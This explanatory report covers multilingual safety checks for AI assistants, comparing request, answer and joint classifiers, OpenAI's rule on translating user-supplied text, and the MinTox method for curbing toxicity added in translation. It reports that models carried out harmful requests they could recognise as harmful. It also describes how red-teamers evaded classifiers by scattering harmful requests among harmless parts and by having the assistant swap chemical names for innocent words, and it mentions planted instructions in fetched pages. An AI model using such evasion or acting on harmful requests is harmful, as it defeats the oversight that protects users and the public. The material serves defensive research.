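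No human checked GPT-5.4-mini's sorting, and some vague answers may be deliberate attempts to avoid helping. If vague answers don't count as failures, the 51.5% for Chinese and Hindi falls to 34.5%. The harm ratings are also less certain in some languages than in others. Native speakers agreed with GPT-4o's ratings on 85% of answers in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi, but none checked the other four languages.

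Other researchers have found the same problem. Under the grading instructions in *AfriGuard*, an answer gets a low safety rating if it is harmless only because it is incoherent, incomplete or off-topic. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) identifies length limits as another cause. Many languages need more tokens than English, so a 768-token limit cut off more of the answers in those languages, and unfinished answers tend to look less harmful. Anyone comparing output languages should therefore count refusals directly and allow enough tokens for a complete answer in every language.

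### What this means for a check on the request

The answer-language experiment supports checking the request. Each English request was identical under both instructions, which set the answer's language in the system prompt rather than in the user's message. A classifier that read only the message would have given the same verdict both times, apart from random variation. If it had flagged 90% of the requests, and its misses were unrelated to which answers turned out harmful, harmful answers would have fallen to about 5.0% of the matched cases with English required and 5.7% with the page's language required. The gap between them would have shrunk from 7.1 points to 0.7.

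The request-language experiment shows that this protection depends on how well the classifier understands the language of the request. A classifier with the closed models' weakness in Igbo would let through many harmful requests, and they would stay harmful in every output language. In a further test, translating the Igbo requests into English reduced the share for which the closed models fetched the page from 73.3% to 50.0%. For Swahili, the rate fell from 55.0% to 42.7%. It barely changed for Chinese and Hindi, where the models already understood nearly all the requests. The rate for the original English requests was 39.1%, so translation removed most, but not all, of the gap between Igbo and English.

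Neither experiment put a separate classifier in front of the assistant, but a side test came close. Nawal and colleagues gave each model the harmful request alone, without the tool, and asked whether it was harmful. The closed models flagged 90.5% of the requests in English and 75.6% in Igbo, while the small open models flagged 67.0% and 33.0%. GPT-4.1 flagged 92.2% of the Igbo requests, yet in the main experiment it fetched the page for 88.5% of them. It must have acted on many requests it could recognise as harmful, which is a good argument for checking for harm in a separate step. Aziz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from models' activations. However, the side test included no harmless requests, so it gives no false positive rate.

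### What the request does not contain

A classifier that reads only the request can't detect harm that appears only in the answer, even if it catches every harmful request. The assistant may add the harm itself, as in the pesticide answer that Lenin and colleagues describe. This can be more likely when the assistant answers in a language where its safety training is weaker. The study by Nawal and colleagues doesn't show how often this happens, because all its main requests were harmful.

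The source-language check also misses retrieved material, because it runs before the assistant has fetched anything. A harmless request can still lead the assistant to a page with harmful content or with instructions that an attacker has planted. The operator can run a harm classifier on the page too, but it has to work in the page's language. If a Portuguese question leads to an English page and a German answer, the operator needs accurate classification in all three languages.

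Intent can also build up over several messages. Asking when a neighbour leaves for work is ordinary, and so is asking which windows open from outside, but the two together may not be. A classifier that reads only the latest message will miss the connection. It will also misjudge a follow-up such as "and now in German, please", which only names an output language and depends on the earlier messages for its meaning. Reading the whole conversation solves this in principle, but it takes more compute, and the classifier has to judge code-mixed text if the user changes language halfway through.

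### Checking the answer

An output check, g(y), covers part of these gaps because it examines the assistant's answer, so it can catch harm that came from the model, a web page or an earlier message. But it has to work in every output language the operator offers. One option is to translate the answer into English first. When Nawal and colleagues did this with the closed models' answers in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili, using GPT-4.1 as the translator, GPT-4o gave the same verdict before and after translation on 95.3% of them. In other samples, translated with the open model NLLB, agreement ranged from 72.4% in Igbo to 94.7% in Haitian Creole. These figures show how much the choice of translator can matter, but not whether either verdict was right.

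An answer can also be hard to judge without the request. Anthropic moved from separate checks of requests and answers to a joint one in its work on constitutional classifiers, which are trained on examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and prohibited content. *HaloGuard 1.0* takes a similar approach but applies it only to requests. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the request and another for the answer. The answer classifier used a less accurate design than the request classifier because that design made it easier to score an answer while the assistant was still writing it.

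In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two weaknesses of that system. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless-looking parts, so the input classifier did not detect it. They could also get the assistant to disguise its answer, for example by replacing chemical names with innocent words. The answer then looked harmless to the output classifier, and only someone who had read the request could tell what it meant.

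The developers' solution is a joint check, g(x, y), which they call an exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then the answer in small batches as the assistant writes it, always with the request as context. The developers did not need to train a new classifier, because their existing input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

Anthropic paid people to try to break both systems with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 attempts against the separate checks and two in about 226,000 against the joint check. The joint check's rate was about half as high, but the numbers are so small that, if the systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The systems also protected different assistants, although the researchers doubt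 that this mattered much. Other evidence also favours the joint check. Four attacks on the separate checks worked on all eight target questions, after an average of 27 hours' work, while only one attack on the joint check did so, after 100 hours.

The joint check used about 50% more compute than the separate checks. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues had a smaller classifier screen every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a larger one. The final version replaced the smaller classifier with a simple one that reads the assistant's own activations, and used less than a fortieth of the compute of the original joint check. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system.

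These trials measured resistance to determined attackers, not accuracy across languages. To check the exchange from Porto jointly, a classifier would have to read both Portuguese and German and relate the two texts. If it understood German poorly, the Portuguese request might still make the answer's meaning clear. This helps only if the classifier uses both texts, which it may not do. Lenin and colleagues found one guard that judged answers almost entirely by their requests.

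### How much two checks catch together

An operator can run a source-language check and an output check on the same exchange and block it if either one flags it. Suppose each misses 20% of harmful exchanges. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they fail on exactly the same exchanges, both miss 20%, and the second check adds nothing. In general, with miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation ρ between the two checks' errors,

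share that both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If each check misses 20% of harmful exchanges, the share that gets past both is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. At a correlation of 0.5, that share is 12%.

Language can cause this kind of correlation. Suppose 80% of harmful exchanges begin in languages that both classifiers handle well, and each classifier misses 5% of these. The other 20% begin in languages that both handle badly, and each misses 80% of these. Each classifier then misses 20% of harmful exchanges overall. The table shows how many exchanges both miss, assuming that their errors are independent within each group of languages.

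| Output language | Calculation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the request | 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.80 × 0.80 | 13% |
| Always German, where the output check misses 20% | 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80 × 0.20 | 4% |

When the request and the answer are in the same language, if one check works poorly in that language, the other tends to as well. If a harmful request in Javanese gets past the source-language check but the answer is in German, the output check may still catch it. The two checks can therefore work better together when the languages differ, provided that the output check works well in the output language.

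The second check also adds false positives, as in the earlier example of a source-language check paired with a translated one. The operator could instead block an exchange only when both checks flag it. If each check catches 80% of harmful exchanges and flags 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, requiring both flags would reduce false positives to 0.25% but also reduce recall to 64%. Anthropic's two-stage system requires both flags, because its second classifier reads only what the first one flags. To protect recall, the developers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

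A source-language check and a joint check are unlikely to make independent errors, because both read the request. Different kinds of classifier may share fewer errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that their activation-based classifier picked up signals that an ordinary guard model missed, and that the two together were more robust than either alone. An operator can measure the overlap in errors by running both checks on the same labelled harmful exchanges and counting how many get past both. The overlap will depend on the pair of languages. Ten source languages and ten output languages make 100 pairs, so it makes sense to start with the pairs users choose most often.

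## When the task itself is translation

Suppose a man in Lisbon receives threats in Portuguese from a former business partner in Berlin, and he asks an assistant to translate them into German for the Berlin police. A source-language check will correctly flag the messages. Blocking the translation would still be a mistake, because it would protect nobody and leave the police with evidence they can't read. Moderators, journalists and courts run into the same problem. All the refusals on Swiss court rulings that Wuhrmann and colleagues counted were errors of this kind.

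### Where the harm lies

A translation request usually has an instruction and a quoted text. In the Lisbon case, only the quoted text is harmful. If the former partner had requested the German translation himself to frighten a German-speaking victim, the quoted text would be identical, but the purpose would also be harmful. A classifier given only the quoted text assigns both requests the same score, so any threshold that blocks the sender's request also blocks the recipient's.

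The user's instruction helps the classifier only when it reveals the purpose of the translation. Many people write just "translate this", and a dedicated translation site often has only a text box and a language menu. A chatbot user can state a purpose, but the classifier cannot verify it.

Harm can also come from a translation error, as when Facebook's software reportedly translated "good morning" as "attack them". Checking the source text cannot detect such an error, because it occurs during translation.

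### Faithful translation and its limits

Meta's No Language Left Behind project, which produced the NLLB translation models in 2022, set the norm that a translator should render toxic text faithfully and add no toxicity. A softened threat misleads the police, and a moderator who reads a softened insult may leave the original online. A translator that refuses toxic text, as Llama 3.1 sometimes did, also fails police and moderators. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) treats preserving harmful expressions as a translation problem in its own right. It proposes a two-stage method with human reviewers for Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, and warns that context-dependent toxicity may still be lost.

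The norm is harder to defend for operational instructions, such as directions for making a weapon. An insult in a police file does little further damage, but working instructions remain dangerous whenever someone new reads them, and a translation gives them more readers. That is a reason to restrict such material in every language, whatever the user's purpose. The restriction would also block people such as counter-terrorism analysts, who need to read this material and would have to get access some other way.

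### OpenAI's rule for text the user supplies

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, tells the model to translate, summarise or classify text the user has supplied, even if it would refuse to write that text itself. The user has to provide the text directly, since a link or a title is not enough. The model must not add disallowed content, fill in missing parts or correct instructions meant for harmful activities. Sexual content involving minors is the only material OpenAI bans absolutely, including in translation.

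OpenAI points to legitimate uses of translation, such as content moderation. It also argues that translating a text adds little risk if the user already has it, and that many other tools could do the same. The first argument is weak when the user can't read the text without a translation, and the second is weak for low-resource languages, which have few good translation tools.

The exception also covers what OpenAI calls information hazards, which include detailed steps for dangerous activities, so the model can translate some operational instructions. But OpenAI's other rules still apply, including one that requires the model to refuse help when a user indicates illicit intent. The model should therefore refuse the sender in Berlin if he mentions that he wants to frighten someone. If he doesn't mention his purpose, he would probably get his translation, because OpenAI also tells the model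 not to question users about their intent when deciding whether to refuse.

The ban on corrections is hard for a translator to follow, because a fluent translation often repairs ambiguous or garbled source text without anyone noticing. Under OpenAI's rule, the model would have to leave a garbled step in dangerous instructions garbled.

The rule used to be broader. According to Silicon's *OpenAI livre les clés du cadrage de ses modèles*, the first version of the Spec, from May 2024, exempted such tasks from all its rules as long as the model added no significant new information. OpenAI announced the latest revision on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarises the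 changelog and mentions no change to the translation rule. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them practically similar. The rule is probably still roughly the same as in 2025.

A filter in front of the model can be stricter than the model's own rule. OpenAI reserves the right to block specific requests at the system level, outside the Spec. An operator who copies OpenAI's rule for the assistant but first screens requests with an ordinary source-language check would block many translations that the rule allows.

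### Comparing the two verdicts

Running one classifier on the source text and another on the translation gives four possible results.

| | Translation flagged | Translation not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Source flagged** | Supplied: the harm came from the user's text | Lost: the translation dropped or softened the harm |
| **Source not flagged** | Added: the harm came from the translator | Passes: neither text appears harmful |

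The operator needs a separate verdict for each text, because a single label for the pair can't show which one the harm came from.

When the user supplied the harm, the operator's policy on quoted text applies, and it may treat a threat differently from weapon instructions. Added harm is a translation error that the system can try to fix. Lost harm is also an error, as with the Bengali translation that turned illegal drugs into medicine, but a filter designed only to block harmful output would miss it. The table also doesn't show changes in degree. If a mild insult becomes a slur, both texts are flagged, and the user appears to have supplied all of the harm.

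### How often translators add toxicity

Most research on the "added" case concerns toxicity, meaning insults, profanity, hate speech and sexual terms. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, measured it by translating 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages with an NLLB model. The sentences, such as "I am a disabled parent", come from HolisticBias, a dataset that uses templates to combine nearly 600 descriptions of people with various nouns. The researchers then searched the translations for words on a list of toxic terms in each language. None of the English sentences contained a word on the English list, so they counted every match as added toxicity.

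The rate ranged from 0% to 5%, and it was below 1% in all but 13 languages. The range stops at 5% partly because the researchers removed languages with higher rates, judging their word lists to be faulty. Translations of nonsense words were toxic most often (3.0%), followed by translations of terms for sexual orientation (1.5%).

Some of the toxicity came from mistranslation, as when "gangly" became a Catalan word for "bastard", and some came from hallucination, in which the model produces words with no counterpart in the source. To tell the two apart, the researchers estimated how much each translated word depended on the source text and how much on the words the model had already written. They treated a source contribution below 40% as a sign of hallucination. Among words that corresponded to the descriptions of people, 45.6% of the toxic ones had a source contribution above 40%, compared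 with 54.8% of the others. Toxicity was about twice as common as usual when the source contribution was low and the translation of a description varied with the noun next to it. An operator could use that combination to select translations for review without a toxicity classifier.

*Omnilingual MT* reports a more recent test covering 207 languages, in which the detector flagged fewer than 1.5% of translations after correction for its bias in each language. The detector and translation models both differed from those used in 2022, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much translation models have improved.

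### MinTox

MinTox is a method for removing added toxicity while leaving supplied toxicity alone. Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, describe four steps:

1. Translate the text in the usual way.
2. Search the translation for toxic words, and deliver it if there are none.
3. Otherwise search the source text, and deliver the translation unchanged if the source is toxic too.
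4. If the source is clean, ban the toxic words found in the translation and translate again.

The ban works during beam search, in which the model builds several candidate translations at once and keeps the most probable. MinTox discards any candidate that would contain a banned word. In one example, the model had translated "stocky" in "I'm a stocky girl" with the Spanish word for "stupid." With that word banned, it correctly used *robusta*.

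Earlier projects had removed training examples in which only one side was toxic, which requires retraining the whole translation model, but MinTox needs no retraining. The table shows how much added toxicity MinTox removed, calculated from the rates before and after. The text-to-text results are for an NLLB model, and the rest are for SeamlessM4T, Meta's model for translating both speech and text.

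| Input and output | Formal sentences, into English | Formal sentences, from English | HolisticBias, from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text | – | 94% | 93% |
| Speech to text | 94% | 83% | 87% |
| Speech to speech | 47% | 25% | 49% |
| Text to speech | 54% | 24% | 26% |

These reductions are large in relative terms, but the rates were already low. In text translation of the formal sentences, the rate of toxic translations fell from 0.59% to 0.03%, or about six fewer per thousand. Translation quality fell slightly on that test, from 17.96 to 17.29 BLEU, and hardly changed in the speech tests. On HolisticBias, an automatic quality estimate for text translation fell from 3.99 to 3.73, so the repairs may have made those translations somewhat worse.

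The researchers used the same word lists to ban words and to measure success, which could make MinTox look better than it is. A native speaker's check of Spanish translations suggests that the effect is small. Of 856 translations that the list flagged before MinTox, 826 were toxic. After MinTox, the list flagged 63, but 76 were toxic, including 17 that the list missed. Toxicity therefore fell by 91%, compared with 93% as measured by the list. The check covered only translations that the list had originally flagged, so it provides no evidence about toxic words that were never on the list.

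In Catalan, 18 of the 21 remaining toxic translations contained the word *porqueria* (filth). MinTox had banned only one way of splitting this word into tokens, so the model could still produce it from other tokens. Banning every word on the list removed more toxicity in a preliminary test, but took more computation and lowered translation quality slightly.

### Speech

MinTox removed at least 83% of added toxicity from written translations and at most 54% from spoken ones. SeamlessM4T translates into text, converts the text into units of sound, and then turns those units into speech. MinTox bans words only at the text stage, so the later stages can still produce something that sounds like a toxic word. The measurements for speech are also less reliable, because the researchers searched transcripts made by an automatic speech recogniser, and some of the remaining toxicity may be transcription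 errors.

Meta's MuTox (2024) is a collection of speech recordings labelled for toxicity, with a classifier trained on them. The classifier can check speech without a transcript or a word list. It uses embeddings that represent speech and text in the same space, so it can compare a spoken request with a written translation.

MuTox's accuracy varies greatly by language. In *Omnilingual MT*, its AUC ranged from 0.645 to 0.949 across 30 languages. The paper's newer detector, OmniTOX, raised the average from 0.798 to 0.860, but its range was slightly wider, from 0.664 to 0.972. Most languages had only 137 to 245 test examples, so part of that spread is due to chance. Even so, a detector that checks both the source text and its translation can be accurate in one language and poor in the other.

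### False cases of added harm

A difference in accuracy between the two languages can make a perfect translator appear to add harm. Let h be the share of texts that are harmful, r_S and r_T the recall in the source and output languages, and f_S and f_T the false positive rates. If every translation is faithful and the two checks make independent errors, then

share that looks added = h(1 − r_S)r_T + (1 − h)(1 − f_S)f_T

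The first term covers harmful texts that only the output check recognises. The second covers harmless texts that only the output check flags.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 Javanese texts with perfect English translations, 200 are harmful. The Javanese check has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 90% and 5% for the English check.

| Apparent result | Harmful texts | Harmless texts |
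|---|---|---|
| Supplied | 108 | 5 |
| Added | 72 | 485 |
| Lost | 12 | 93 |
| Passes | 8 | 9,217 |

The translator seems to have added harm to 557 texts, or 5.6%, more than the highest rate in the 2022 study. With the same two classifiers, translation in the opposite direction, from English into Javanese, would seem to add harm to only 105 texts but remove it from 557. Because most texts are harmless, the false positive rate of the output check matters most.

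This problem affects the published measurements. Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge that differences between languages in their study may reflect the sensitivity of the word lists as well as the quality of the translations. The MinTox speech tests left out Igbo, Burmese, Nepali and Assamese because the lists flagged too much in those languages.

An operator can estimate the false cases by running both classifiers on careful human translations of similar texts. If 5.6% of those appear to add harm and 6.1% of machine translations do, the machine translator is responsible for about half a percentage point. But this corrects only the overall rate and doesn't identify which translations are wrong.

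A system like MinTox acts on individual translations, so missing a harmful source text does more damage than a wrong statistic would. In the example, 72 harmful texts look harmless in Javanese, so MinTox would treat their faithful English translations as errors and try to remove the toxic words. If the Portuguese list lacked a regional insult that the German list covered, the police in Berlin could receive a milder message than the man in Lisbon received. The HolisticBias results can't show how often this happens, because none of the English sentences contained a listed toxic word.

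*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) raises the related concern that methods for reducing toxicity can suppress legitimate dialect, code-mixing and expressions of identity. It calls for tests that measure how much of the original style and cultural content survives. Until such tests exist for translation, it is safer for police, courts and moderators to mark a suspicious word for the reader and leave the translation unchanged.
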